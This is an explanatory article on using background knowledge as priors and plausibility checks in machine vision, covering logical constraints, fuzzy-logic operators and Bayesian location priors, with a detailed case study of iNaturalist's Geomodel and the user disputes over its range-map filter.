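# Background knowledge as a prior and as a plausibility check in machine vision

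## What a knowledge prior and a plausibility check are

Machine vision is the branch of computing that extracts information from images, such as which animal a photograph shows, where the pedestrians are in a frame of video, or which pixels of a scan belong to the heart. Almost all current systems are neural networks, which learn a task from examples and store what they learn as numerical weights. Nobody tells a network outright that a traffic light shows one colour at a time, or that kangaroos do not live wild in Norway, and it may or may not learn such facts from its examples. Since the late 1980s, researchers have tried to supply them separately. The knowledge can act as a prior, which shifts the network's predictions towards answers that the knowledge makes likely, or as a plausibility check, which tests a finished prediction and flags, rejects or corrects it.

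This work responds to errors that a person would reject at once. Detectors trained on driving video have marked the same traffic light as red and green at the same time. *Commonsense Reasoning in Computer Vision* (Mahmud, Barua and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a detected cup floating in mid-air and a chair upside down on a ceiling.

*Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning* (Li, Zheng and Ling, 2026) measured a less conspicuous case. It tested vision-language models, which take an image together with a question in words, on photographs of plants, asking about each level of the biological classification down to the species. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model from Alibaba, identified the right species for 55.0% of the plants but got every level right for only 32.8%. So in about two of every five cases where it identified the species correctly, it got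 the genus, family or another higher level wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 63.0% and 35.5%. Both models are old by now, but the missing knowledge is simple. The species determines every level above it, and any botanical database lists those levels.

### Why more training data does not reliably help

Even very large image collections contain few examples of rare things. CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021 to match images with captions, reaches 60–80% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. According to *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (2024), its accuracy drops below 10% on more than ten concepts, including the night snake. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) reports that performance on a concept improves linearly only as the number of examples grows exponentially. Each further gain of the same size therefore requires a multiple of the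 data that the last one did, and for an obscure snake, that many photographs do not exist. Similarly, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), which covers models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, reports that resistance to deliberately altered images rises only logarithmically with the amount of data.

Captions also leave gaps, because people do not write down what everyone can see. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a web collection of some two billion images, express a spatial relation that the picture shows, while the word "black" alone appears in 3.2%. On tests of spatial relations, counting, negation and time, open models scored on average 54 points below people, and neither more data, larger models, nor captions translated from other languages closed the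 gap. Models can learn what captions usually omit, but the data has to be collected for that purpose. Annotators who received more specific instructions wrote two to three times as many spatial and counting descriptions of the same pictures, and training on descriptions collected this way improved the models.

Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues point out in *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* that it is not feasible to record a data set in which the car is about to hit another road user. In its description of the project *KI Wissen*, the German research institute fortiss gives ethical reasons for the scarcity of such data. Simulation supplies some of the missing data.

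The second half of the plant experiment complicates the case against training. Li and colleagues took a model with a tenth of the large model's parameters and trained it on ten images each of 3,771 plant species, teaching it to name the species first and then use that name to answer the other questions. Its score for getting every level right rose from 17.7% to 63.0%, nearly double the large model's score. It also beat the large model on animals, which it had not trained on (43.7% against 35.7%), but not on a separate set of birds (60.7% against 66.4%). Well-targeted training can evidently put a lot of structured knowledge into the weights. Yet the trained model still named 74.4% of the plant species correctly, eleven points above its score for getting every level right, and looking up the other levels in a table from the species name would have eliminated that gap.

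### Terms and taxonomy

That lookup table is a small *knowledge base*, an explicit store of facts or rules about the world that is kept separate from the model's weights. Other examples are maps, lists of logical rules, tables of which objects tend to occur together, and ontologies, which are formal catalogues of categories and their relations. The *main model* is the learned vision model whose predictions the knowledge is meant to improve.

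An *informed prior* is a probability for each possible answer, based on background knowledge, which the model combines with evidence from the image. A *plausibility check* tests a finished prediction against background knowledge. A prior affects every prediction, including those that contradict nothing, while a check affects only predictions that conflict with background knowledge and so misses every plausible mistake.

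A *hard constraint* is a rule that no output may break, and a prediction that breaks no hard constraint is *admissible*. *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz, 2022) uses two examples: a shark is a fish, and a shark is not a trout. Both are true by definition, so it is safe to forbid outputs that break them. A *soft rule* carries a weight and makes some outputs less likely without forbidding them. Soft rules suit most everyday knowledge because it has exceptions. For example, cups usually rest on surfaces, but a photograph can show one falling.

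The usual term for all of this is informed machine learning. *Informed Machine Learning* (von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues, 2019) defines it as learning from both data and prior knowledge, where the knowledge exists beforehand, is separate from the data, and enters the process explicitly. The paper sorts methods by where the knowledge comes from (natural science, social science, expert experience, general world knowledge), by its form (logic rules, equations, graphs, probabilities, simulation results and a few others), and by the stage at which it enters. For example, the classification of plants is scientific knowledge in the form of a graph, and "not red and green together" is world knowledge in the form of a logic rule.

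Weather forecasters have combined physical models with measurements since the 1950s, before the idea had its current name. In 1989 Shavlik and Towell presented KBANN, which translated if-then rules into a neural network, with facts as input neurons and conclusions as output neurons. In 2014 Deng and colleagues brought exclusion rules into image classification, such as the rule that a fish cannot be both a shark and a trout. According to the periodisation of Mahmud and colleagues, the main trend since about 2022 has been away from explicit rules. Large models instead absorb much of their common sense during training, which makes it harder to inspect and control.

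### Where knowledge can enter, and what it can guarantee

von Rueden and colleagues distinguish four points of entry: the training data, the set of functions that the model can represent, the learning algorithm and the final result. Cui, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge-augmented Deep Learning and Its Applications*, arrive at nearly the same four. It helps to split the last of them, because correcting an output and merely watching it carry different guarantees.

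Knowledge can enter through the *training data*, for instance as simulated near-collisions. This requires no change to the model, but it doesn't guarantee that any single prediction will be consistent with that knowledge, because the network may not generalise from the training examples.

Background knowledge can shape the *architecture*. Convolutional networks, for example, build in the assumption that an object stays the same object wherever it appears in the frame. Cui and colleagues recommend this route when the knowledge must hold strictly, but it is safe only if later training cannot undo the structure. In KBANN, the rules set the starting weights, which were then trained further, and Giunchiglia and colleagues note that training on new rules often corrupted the original ones.

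The most common route is the *loss function*, the number that training tries to make small. The designer adds a term that measures how badly the outputs violate the knowledge:

total loss = λ₁ × (error on the labels) + λ₂ × (penalty for complexity) + λ₃ × (violation of the knowledge)

The weights λ balance the terms of the loss. Because the violation term needs no labels, the model can also learn from unannotated images. However, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints*, stress that reducing such a loss does not ensure that the constraints hold, and the rules are no longer checked after training.

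How much such a term helps a network follow the rules depends heavily on the task. Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, trained networks with and without one. On ROAD-R, a set of driving videos with logical requirements attached, the term raised the share of predictions that satisfied the rules from 0.65 to 0.81. The share rose from 0.11 to 0.23 on a Sudoku task, and from 0.06 to 0.88 on a task about people's rankings of sushi. Although the network followed the rules more often on ROAD-R, its accuracy barely changed. Its F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, went from 0.27 to 0.28.

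*Output correction* is the easiest way to get firm guarantees. One method adds a final layer to the network that, for any input, sets the probability of every inadmissible combination to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. Suppose a detector gives "red" a probability of 0.8 and "green" 0.6 for the same light. If we treat the two as independent, "both" has probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, "red only" 0.32, "green only" 0.12 and "neither" 0.08. Since a light cannot be both red and green, the layer sets the 0.48 to zero and divides the others by the remaining 0.52, which gives 0.62 for red only, 0.23 for green only and 0.15 for neither.

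This guarantees consistency with the rules but does not guarantee accuracy. In the experiments of Bortolotti and colleagues, a layer of this kind with correct rules reached an F1 of 0.31 on ROAD-R, compared with 0.27 for the unconstrained network. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, it reached 0.35, compared with 0.52 for the unconstrained network. Some layers also handle only rules that are the same for every image. *DisjunctiveNet* (2026) identifies this limit in an earlier design and instead moves each output to the nearest point allowed by the rules for that input. This matters when the allowed answers depend on circumstances, for example when a map is used to limit the answers to species that live where the photograph was taken.

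A *separate monitor* checks the main model's outputs without changing the model. In the scheme of von Rueden and colleagues, predictions that conflict with known constraints are "discarded or marked as suspicious". A monitor can work with a model whose internals are inaccessible, and an engineer can test the monitor separately. It can be relied on to detect only violations of the rules it contains, and only when its own inputs are correct. If the model reports red and green lights together, the monitor can flag the conflict but can't determine which colour is correct, and someone still has to decide what the car does in the meantime.

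All of this assumes that the rules are correct, and whether hard or soft encoding is better when they are not is disputed. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) argues that soft encodings have an advantage because they can find a reasonable compromise when data and knowledge disagree. Bortolotti and colleagues found that soft encodings can also do badly. They had language models write the rules from plain descriptions, and when the descriptions were brief, only about half of the formulas were exactly right. One faulty formula allowed just 2% of the valid answers. Used as a hard layer, it made the other 98% impossible to predict, and F1 fell by 0.11. Used as a loss term, a formula with the same defect conflicted with the labels throughout training. The resulting model satisfied neither the labels nor the formula, and its consistency with the true rules fell by about 0.3. Formulas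 that were too permissive did almost no damage, which suggests leaving out a doubtful rule.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) points out that several different assignments of meaning to a network's internal concepts may satisfy the same constraints, even when those constraints are correct. A model can then obey every rule while its "pedestrian" concept does not mean pedestrian, which the literature calls a *reasoning shortcut*.

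### Combining an image with a prior

An informed prior needs a rule for merging two opinions, one from the image and one from the context (the place, the date, the surroundings). Mac Aodha, Cole and Perona (2019), in *Presence-Only Geographical Priors for Fine-Grained Image Classification*, derive the standard one for photographs of animals and plants with a known location. Write y for the answer, say a species. Bayes' theorem gives

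P(y | image, context) = P(image, context | y) × P(y) / P(image, context)

Now assume that, once the species is known, the image and the context carry no further information about each other. This is *conditional independence*, and it lets the joint term split:

P(image, context | y) = P(image | y) × P(context | y)

Apply Bayes' theorem again to each factor. P(image | y) becomes P(y | image) × P(image) / P(y), and the context term takes the same form. Putting both back leaves two divisions by P(y), one of which cancels against the P(y) already there. The terms without y are the same for every species, so they drop out when the results are rescaled to sum to one:

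P(y | image, context) ∝ P(y | image) × P(y | context) / P(y)

The first factor is the classifier's output and the second is the informed prior. P(y), the base rate, is how common the species is overall in the data.

Mac Aodha and colleagues illustrate the problem with the European toad and the spiny toad, which look alike but tend to live in different parts of Europe. The following numbers are invented. Both species have a base rate of 0.5, and the classifier gives the spiny toad 0.6 and the European toad 0.4. Where the photograph was taken, nine in ten toads are European toads. The spiny toad then scores 0.6 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.12 and the European toad 0.4 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.72. Rescaled, these scores become 14% and 86%, so adding the location reverses the classifier's ranking.

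Now suppose the photograph shows a spiny toad clearly, so the classifier gives that species 0.95, but its prior at that location is only 0.02. The scores are 0.95 × 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.038 for the spiny toad and 0.05 × 0.98 / 0.5 = 0.098 for the European toad. The prior therefore overturns the classifier's correct result, and the system answers "European toad" with 72% confidence.

If both sets of probabilities are accurate, the system in that example is right to report 72%, because 72% of photographs that look like this one and come from such a place do show European toads. It will still be wrong about the unusual animal, which may be the one a biologist most wants to hear about. If the prior is mistaken, because the map is out of date or few people have surveyed the area, the problem is worse, since the error repeats for every photograph taken there. A prior of exactly zero acts as a hard constraint,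 because multiplying by zero gives zero however clear the image is.

The division by P(y) is easy to forget. Mac Aodha and colleagues leave it out by explicitly assuming that all species are equally common. Mahmud and colleagues write the combination as the product P(Y | X) × P(Y | K), where X is the observed evidence and K is the knowledge, without stating such a condition. Suppose that 80% of all the toads in the data are European, that the classifier is undecided at 0.5, and that 80% of the toads at the location are also European. The location then adds no information, and the full rule leaves the answer undecided, with 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.8 for the European toad and 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.2 for the alternative. The plain product favors the European toad by 0.8 to 0.2 because it counts the base rate twice. Leaving out the division therefore favors common classes over rare ones.

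The independence assumption can fail in a similar way. Mac Aodha and colleagues concede that an image may contain information about its location, for example in the background. If a toad is too blurred to identify, the classifier might use the vegetation behind it to assign a probability of 0.8 to European toad. The map also gives 0.8, based only on the same geography. With equal base rates, the rule returns 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%, when the evidence justifies only 80%. Combining a classifier that relies on backgrounds with a prior built from the same surroundings will therefore produce overconfident predictions.

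### Soft truth values

Logical rules have to be connected to the network differently. In ordinary logic "red and green" is either true or false, while a network outputs numbers such as 0.8 and 0.6, and training requires a direction in which to adjust them. The usual solution is to borrow *soft truth values* from fuzzy logic, which are numbers from 0 to 1 that measure how far a statement or rule holds. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) describes how to compute with these values. If A has the value a, then "not A" has the value 1 − a. For "A and B" there are several candidate functions, known as *t-norms*, which all agree with ordinary logic when the inputs are exactly 0 or 1 but differ in between.

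For the rule "not both red and green", with red at 0.8 and green at 0.6, the three common t-norms give:

| t-norm | Value of "A and B" | "Red and green" | "Not both red and green" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, a + b − 1) | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Gödel | min(a, b) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Product | a × b | 0.48 | 0.52 |

A check that flags rules with truth values below 0.5 would flag this light under Gödel but pass it under the other two. The product value, 0.52, is also the probability mass that remained in the output layer above. If the two outputs are independent probabilities, the product form gives the probability that the rule holds.

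The forms also change the outputs differently during training. To make the rule truer, the Gödel form lowers only the smaller output, green. The product form lowers both, and green a little more strongly. The Łukasiewicz form lowers both equally until they sum to 1 and then stops, so red and green at 0.5 each count as full compliance. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes the same patterns in general terms, and adds that the product form's training signal fades when any of the values it joins approaches zero.

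The Łukasiewicz form gives very low joint values when it combines many statements. Ten statements that are each 0.9 true have a joint value of max(0, 9 − 9) = 0, where there is no slope for training to follow. *Evaluating Relaxations of Logic for Neural Networks* (2021) reports that the Łukasiewicz form best preserved the laws of logic in theory, but networks could not learn from it in practice. The Gödel form was unstable unless training had begun with another form, and a version of the product form worked best.

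A network can also better satisfy a rule of the type "if A then B" by lowering its confidence in A, so that it stops recognising the things the rule is about. Van Krieken and colleagues use a picture with two objects and the rule that any part of a chair is a cushion or an armrest. The model's confidence is 0.9 that the first object is a chair and 0.95 that the second is part of it, but only 0.5 that the second is a cushion and 0.1 that it is an armrest. The sensible correction is to raise the confidence in "cushion". In the product form, the rule has a truth value of about 0.62, and raising "cushion" is the most effective way to increase it, but lowering "chair" is a bit more than half as effective. The imbalance between these two routes is one of their main findings, and the combinations of operators that learned best in their experiments no longer obeyed the usual laws of logic.

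### Measures

Whether knowledge has improved a model is a question about its errors, which researchers count against the *ground truth*, the labels they take as correct in training and evaluation. The later cases use these measures:

- Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the model's highest-scoring answer is correct.
- Precision is the share of the model's detections that are real, and recall is the share of the real cases that the model detects. F1 is their harmonic mean.
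- Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that a predicted region shares with the true one, divided by the total area that the two cover.
- Mean average precision (mAP) averages a detector's precision over all levels of recall and then over all classes, where a predicted box usually counts as correct if its IoU with a true box passes a threshold such as 0.5.
- The Dice score is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, so an IoU of 0.5 corresponds to a Dice score of 0.67.

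Standard metrics such as top-1 accuracy don't distinguish an understandable mistake from an absurd one. A classifier loses as much top-1 accuracy for confusing two similar toads as for mistaking a toad for a penguin. Studies of background knowledge therefore often also measure how well predictions follow the rules, for example by reporting the share that satisfy all of them. That share alone is easy to inflate, because a detector that never reports traffic lights can't break the rule that a light is not both red and green.

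## Identifying species with the help of range maps

iNaturalist is a non-profit website and app where people upload photographs of plants, animals and fungi and help to identify one another's finds. An image classifier suggests names for each photograph. Since June 2023 the site has combined those suggestions with an informed prior from a second network, the Geomodel, which iNaturalist introduced in a post that September. The classifier receives only the image. The Geomodel receives only the location and returns a score for each species it covers, about 80,000 of them at the launch. By January 2026 the two covered 112,613 species and higher groups, according to Scott Loarie (2026), in *Updated computer vision model and geomodel with over 1,000 new taxa*.

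Relatively few species have expert-drawn range maps, the obvious knowledge base for such a prior, and many of these maps are out of date on release, as Cole, Van Horn and colleagues (2023) point out in *Spatial Implicit Neural Representations for Global-Scale Species Mapping*. The Geomodel instead estimates each range from user-uploaded sightings, with an elevation map as its only other source. It can therefore map a huge number of species, but gaps and errors in the sightings can carry over into the maps.

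### Learning a range from sightings alone

People upload photographs of the species they find, so sightings show where a species was present but not where it was absent. Confirming an absence takes skilled observers who search an area exhaustively. Ecologists call sighting records *presence-only* data. They are hard to train on because a network that predicted every species everywhere would fit every record.

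In 2019 Mac Aodha and colleagues dealt with this by assuming that a species is absent wherever nobody has reported it. They call this a very strong assumption, but it lets the prior strongly suppress the classifier's wrong answers. Their network used the time of year as well as the location, and during training it also learned a profile of each photographer. A lack of duck reports from a lake is weak evidence that it has no ducks if the photographer often photographs ducks, but very little evidence if they only photograph orchids.

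They tested the prior on two iNaturalist collections, with 5,089 and 8,142 categories, and on two collections of bird photographs, and reported a large improvement over the classifier alone. For some of the bird tests, the locations were missing or unsuitable, so the researchers gave each photograph the location of a sighting of the same species from eBird, a database of bird records. This made those tests easier than real use in one respect. Because the image and the location came from different birds, the background of the photograph could not reveal the location it was paired with, so the independence assumption that justifies multiplying the two scores was guaranteed to hold.

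Cole and colleagues scaled the approach up to 35.5 million iNaturalist sightings of 47,375 species, each with at least 50 sightings. Their network first converts longitude and latitude into sines and cosines, so that the left and right edges of the map meet. A *location encoder* turns these into 256 numbers that describe the place, and a final layer computes a score between 0 and 1 for each species. Since all species share the encoder, sightings of other species improve the predictions for a species with few sightings. The method is called spatial implicit neural representation (SINR) because the map exists only in the network's weights, from which the network can compute a value for any point on Earth.

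Their full "assume negative" loss works as follows. Take a sighting of species s at place x, and draw a random place r anywhere on the globe. With S species in total and ŷ for the network's scores,

loss = −(1/S) × [ λ log ŷₛ(x) + Σ log(1 − ŷⱼ(x)) over all j other than s + Σ log(1 − ŷⱼ(r)) over all j ]

The first term rewards a high score for the observed species. The second treats every other species as absent from that place, and the third treats all species as absent from the random place. Many of these assumed absences are false, but nearly all of the world's species are missing from any one place. With 47,375 species, each sighting supplies one positive label and 94,749 assumed negatives, so the weight λ has to be large to keep the negatives from outweighing the positive.

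It is worth working out what score this loss favours, because the result is not quite the probability that a species lives somewhere. Let p be the species' share of all sightings around a place, and let u be the number of random points that fall there for each sighting. If the network could fit every place separately, the loss would be lowest at

ŷ = λp / (λp + 1 − p + u)

Suppose that λ is 1,000 and one in a thousand local sightings is of the species. Where people upload about as many sightings as there are random points (u = 1), the best score is 0.33. Where they upload a tenth as many (u = 10), it falls to 0.08, although the species makes up the same share of sightings. Other species' scores fall similarly at the thinly surveyed place, so the order of the suggestions hardly changes. But a fixed cut-off of 0.1, for example, would include the species at the first place and exclude it at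 the second. When a user objected that the Geomodel's maps show where people are likely to *observe* a species, not where it occurs, Loarie agreed that separating the two would be a good future direction.

Adding more environmental data seems to help little. Cole and colleagues, quoted in the forum thread *Add climate data to the geomodel*, report that coordinates alone were 95% as good as environmental features for helping an image classifier. iNaturalist also tried variables such as rainfall and found no significant improvement over elevation. The lack of spatial detail is a more serious limitation. *Hybrid Spatial Representations for Species Distribution Modeling* (2024), which presents a later location model, notes that predictions from the earlier networks often have limited spatial precision.

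### What the prior adds

Before the Geomodel, iNaturalist used a simpler prior. It divided the world into one-degree cells of latitude and longitude, counted the sightings of each species in each cell, and weighted the classifier's suggestions by the relative counts. This method could not extend a range into places that nobody had surveyed, and errors in individual records could distort the range. For example, the range of the Mexican treehopper, an insect, included a cell in southern Brazil, probably because of one misidentified record.

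iNaturalist compared the two priors in 2023:

| Method | Top-1 accuracy | Errors per 100 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier alone | 75% | 25 |
| Classifier with one-degree grid | 83% | 17 |
| Classifier with Geomodel | 87% | 13 |

Location information therefore removed almost half of the errors, and two-thirds of that improvement came from counting sightings. The Geomodel beat the grid in every geographic and taxonomic group that iNaturalist examined, and its parameters need less than 2% of the space that the grid data takes up, which makes it small enough for a phone. The accuracy gains are net figures, so they do not show how many correct answers the prior overturned while correcting a larger number of wrong ones.

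Accuracy has since risen, even as the number of species has grown. Loarie (2024), in *New Computer Vision Model (v2.12) with 1,983 new taxa*, reports an average of 89.1%, about two points of which came from a change in how the site crops photographs. Accuracy ranged from the 60s in Africa to the 90s in Europe and North America. iNaturalist's *New Computer Vision Model (v2.16) with over 1,000 new species!* put the average at 90.7% in October 2024.

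iNaturalist uses the Geomodel in two ways to choose its suggestions. First, it multiplies the classifier's score for a species by the Geomodel's score for that species at that location. A low Geomodel score makes a species less likely to come top but does not rule it out. Second, it applies a threshold to each species' Geomodel scores to map the hexagonal cells where the species is "expected nearby". As iNaturalist's *What does "Expected Nearby" mean?* (2024) explains, the site by default displays only species that both resemble the photograph and are expected nearby. This filter is a hard constraint unless the user turns it off.

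In the 2023 test, the filter kept the right species 94% of the time. In the other 6% of cases, the list shown to the user did not include it. Loarie told a user that such misses can come from gaps in the Geomodel's data or from errors in the image classifier, so the map may not have caused all of them. The old grid also kept the right species 94% of the time, so the Geomodel improved the ranking but did not make the filter less likely to remove the right species.

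If no visually similar species is expected nearby, the site lists similar species from anywhere. This fallback does not cover the most dangerous case, in which the map wrongly excludes the right species but includes a look-alike. The list is then not empty, so the site does not use the fallback, and the user sees a plausible wrong answer labeled "expected nearby."

The Geomodel also does not take the time of year into account, although Mac Aodha and colleagues did. Soon after the launch, a birdwatcher complained that the model marked migratory species as expected several months before they would arrive.

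### The same map as a plausibility check

If the Geomodel gives a species a very low score at a place where somebody has reported it, the name, the location or the map is probably wrong. In 2023 iNaturalist ranked 2.1 million dragonfly records by this score and sent the 223 most unusual to the dragonfly expert Dennis Paulson, who found that 197 (88%) had the wrong name. A fly expert examined the 365 most unusual of 500,000 hoverfly records and found that 267 (73%) were misidentified. The hoverfly sample reached further down the ranking (0.07% of the records, compared with 0.01%), which may explain some of the difference.

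These hit rates are excellent, but they don't measure how many errors the check missed. iNaturalist has since estimated that about 1% of its Research Grade records, whose species the community has agreed on, are incorrect. If that rate held for the dragonflies, about 21,000 of the 2.1 million records would be wrong, and the 197 errors that Paulson confirmed would be less than 1% of them. Checking further down the list would find more errors, presumably at a lower hit rate. It would still miss dragonflies mistaken for another species from the same area, because their location is not unusual.

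The 26 dragonfly records that were not misidentified included some of the most valuable in the collection. One showed a slaty skimmer in Colorado, beyond the species' known range. Others only revealed gaps in the map. For example, the Geomodel flagged a highland meadowhawk in Haiti as unusual, but Paulson did not consider it so. Automatically deleting the top 223 records would have removed 197 errors, but also the evidence that species are moving into new areas.

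iNaturalist turned its plausibility check into a search tool for human reviewers. *Using the Geomodel to Highlight Unusual Observations*, from October 2024, describes filters that sort records by their Geomodel score and show those outside the expected range. Its example is the Joro spider, an Asian species that is spreading across the southeastern United States. The most unusual sighting was in Oklahoma, followed by two in Boston. iNaturalist hopes the tool will eventually give early warning of invasive species, but says that for now most of the records it finds are mistakes. A user who looked at the 20 most unusual records in Alaska judged 18 to be likely errors and two to be possible discoveries.

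The same post gives an example of a false alarm. Italian cave salamanders have an introduced population in Germany, with more than 60 sightings on the site, but the Geomodel's expected range left out this population, so the model flagged every one of those sightings. The ranking can also be odd. One user's "most unusual" record was a barnacle on a Californian beach, a few metres outside an expected cell, while a white wagtail hundreds of miles from its nearest expected cell ranked in the lower half of the same list. Another user suspected that the scores are not comparable between species, and found that the tool worked best on one species at a time.

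### Cells that leave out their own sightings

On 30 June 2025 iNaturalist switched the Geomodel's training method from GRID to SINR. According to its explanation, quoted in the forum thread *CV suggestions have gotten much, much worse at San Jacinto Mountain*, GRID lists the species that people have recorded in each cell and trains a network to predict that list, while SINR learns from individual sightings and artificial absences. GRID is different from the old one-degree grid, which involved no network. iNaturalist considered SINR stronger at mapping but expected it to "catch up" at helping the image classifier, which implies that SINR was still behind when it went live.

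Users soon found maps that contradicted the site's own records. The plant *Bossiaea stephensonii* grows around Sydney in two main clusters. According to the San Jacinto thread, the new map omitted the southern cluster, which held 137 of the 214 records. Staff found possible errors in how the model encoded elevation, apologised, and released version 2.23 with some fixes. For version 2.24, they returned to GRID "until we are more confident in the alternative approach", according to a post quoted in *CV suggesting taxa not known from the region with confidence*. A staff member confirms the return in *Force computer vision to back off on the specificity of suggested IDs* and attributes it to community feedback.

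iNaturalist still appears to use GRID. It announced versions 2.26 and 2.27 in November 2025 and January 2026 without mentioning another switch. The website was using version 2.30 by July 2026, when iNaturalist (2026) put a simplified copy of that model on phones. The evidence for the most recent versions is indirect, but users who examined the maps in 2026 described the model as GRID.

Going back fixed some of the maps but not the underlying weakness. Version 2.23 had brought the sighting that started the San Jacinto thread inside the expected range, but now it fell just outside again. In the thread, a staff member later blamed the steep terrain and the way the cell boundaries happen to fall there. The north face of San Jacinto Peak rises about 3,000 metres in 11 kilometres, while each published cell covers roughly 1,800 square kilometres.

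A thread from 2026, *Geomodel Hexagons Still Lacking Basic Error Checking*, describes a case in California's Sequoia National Park. The park has many records of the shrub *Malacothamnus fremontii* and none of its relative *M. orbiculatus*. Yet in one cell with several sightings of *M. fremontii*, the map excluded that species and included *M. orbiculatus*. With the filter on, *M. orbiculatus* was the only *Malacothamnus* species that the site suggested for a photograph of *M. fremontii*. With the filter off, *M. fremontii* appeared in second place, so the prior had removed a correct suggestion from the classifier.

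A contributor who posts as einsum traced the mistake to elevation. Under GRID, each cell has a single elevation value, measured at its centre. This cell's centre lies at about 3,000 metres, but the sightings come from its edge, at about 1,000 metres. The network has learned from other cells that *M. fremontii* grows at low elevations, which is a reasonable pattern, but the cell's elevation value is wrong for the sightings and leads it to give the species a low score. It gives *M. orbiculatus* a high score because that species occurs in neighbouring cells with high centres.

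Grouping sightings into cells also discards their number. A South African botanist commenting on the 2024 tool pointed out that *Serruria cyanoides*, a Cape shrub, had 110 of its 120 records in one cell and the other 10 in another, which amounts to two positive examples under GRID. He estimated that at least 10–20% of the region's plant species each fit into a single cell. Smaller cells would help, but staff expect that they would require more computing power and might reveal the locations of threatened species.

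Elevation does not explain every case. The map for the fern *Asplenium flaccidum* covers New Zealand and some islands to the south where nobody has recorded it, but leaves out Australia, although the fern has a bit over 100 records in the east of the country. Einsum guessed that the training sample contained too few of these records to lift the scores above the threshold.

### The dispute over an override

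The user who opened the thread proposed a simple fix in which the site, after training, would mark a species as expected in any cell that already has a certain number of confirmed sightings. The model would be needed only for cells where nobody has recorded the species. Several others agreed, and some could not understand why the site did not already do this.

One objection is that a single misidentified sighting could put a species on the local list and lead other people to repeat the mistake. Requiring at least five or ten records, as one participant suggested, would prevent most such cases, but not those where many people confuse a species in the same way.

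Einsum's objection was more fundamental. Suppose a cell has a red bird on its mountains and a similar yellow bird in one valley at its edge. The override would offer the yellow bird for photographs taken anywhere in the cell, even on the summits, and might push the red bird out of first place. Einsum argued that nobody could call the override an improvement without measuring how often this would happen, because users report the current map's failures but cannot report the errors it prevents.

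Supporters replied that leaving out the right species is much worse than including a wrong one, because the omission misleads everyone who relies on the list, while the extra species does harm only if somebody picks it. According to a later post, the Geomodel already predicts the Eurasian eagle-owl across large parts of the United States, yet a user who regularly reviews bird records in two of the affected counties had never seen anybody choose it. This argument is good for species that look unlike anything local, but weaker for look-alikes. The *Malacothamnus* case involved a wrongly included species that was easy to mistake for the right one.

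The disagreement seems narrower than the participants made it out to be. The filter and the weighting are separate steps, so the site could let a recorded species through the filter and keep its low Geomodel score. The yellow bird would then be on the list, but it would rank first only if it matched the photograph enough better than the other species to outweigh that score. Einsum considered this and objected that the low score also results from the elevation mistake. That is true, so the right species would often rank lower than it should, but users would at least see it on the list, which is mainly what the supporters were asking for.

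A better fix would use the photograph's elevation, as einsum proposed, or give the network each cell's lowest and highest elevation, as another user suggested. None of these options has published test results. iNaturalist's release posts compare average accuracy between versions but do not report how often the filter removes the right answer. One participant suggested calculating, for each species, the share of its records that falls inside expected cells. This would require only data the site already has, and would show whether the problem affects a few mountain plants or thousands of species.

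### Do the suggestions shape the labels?

The most serious objection to this method is that it may be circular. The map filters the suggestions users choose from, and iNaturalist trains the next classifier and the next map on the labels they choose. It then scores both against labels from the same community, so an error could lead to labels that appear to confirm it.

One participant in the 2026 thread lives in a city whose largest park is at sea level, on the edge of a map cell that otherwise covers mountains. The map excludes eastern grey squirrels from that cell, although thousands live there. People told him that they had recognised a grey squirrel but recorded it as a Douglas squirrel, because the app did not suggest the grey one and they concluded that it did not live there.

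In late 2025, following a change in bird taxonomy, iNaturalist split one toucan species, *Pteroglossus torquatus*, in two. *iNaturalist bird recognition regressed in the last month or so* explains that both species inherit the old species' predictions until the next model update, so the site could suggest the southern species, *P. erythropygius*, in Central America, far north of its range. An experienced identifier then noticed many observers in Costa Rica and Panama choosing that name, an error that had been uncommon there. This was close to a natural experiment because the birds had not changed. The suggestions are therefore the most likely cause, although the new name may also have confused some people.

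Wrong labels can also alter the maps. A mushroom enthusiast commenting on the 2024 release wrote that North Americans have long misidentified local chanterelles as the Eurasian *Cantharellus cibarius*. The site now suggests *C. cibarius* in North America based on location, although the commenter knew of no confirmed record there.

Finally, the accuracy figures depend on the same community. For its release posts, iNaturalist tests the model on 1,000 Research Grade records per group, none of which were used in training, and counts a suggestion as correct if it matches the community's identification. Another commenter objected that the test is not independent if people used iNaturalist's suggestions to make those identifications.

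Most of the 12-point gain from the Geomodel is probably real and not an illusion of this kind. In a December 2025 experiment, iNaturalist asked qualified users to re-identify a random sample that included about 5,500 Research Grade records. They confirmed 91% and rejected 1%, and no qualified user reviewed most of the remaining 8% in time. As a rough estimate, if the labels in the 2023 test were of similar quality and every wrong label happened to favor the Geomodel, the rejected labels would account for between one and two points of the gain. Even if all the unreviewed labels were wrong too, the total would stay below ten points.

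The reviewers behind this estimate were not fully independent. To qualify, they needed at least three earlier identifications of the species or group in that country that the community had later agreed with. They also worked in the site's ordinary identification tool, where they could see the existing names. Some experts also use the range map. A commenter on the launch post doubted that anyone can reliably tell California's three *Pseudacris* tree frogs apart by appearance, yet nearly all the identifications on the site match a published range map. For such species, a prior based on location will score very well against the labels whether or not the range map is right.

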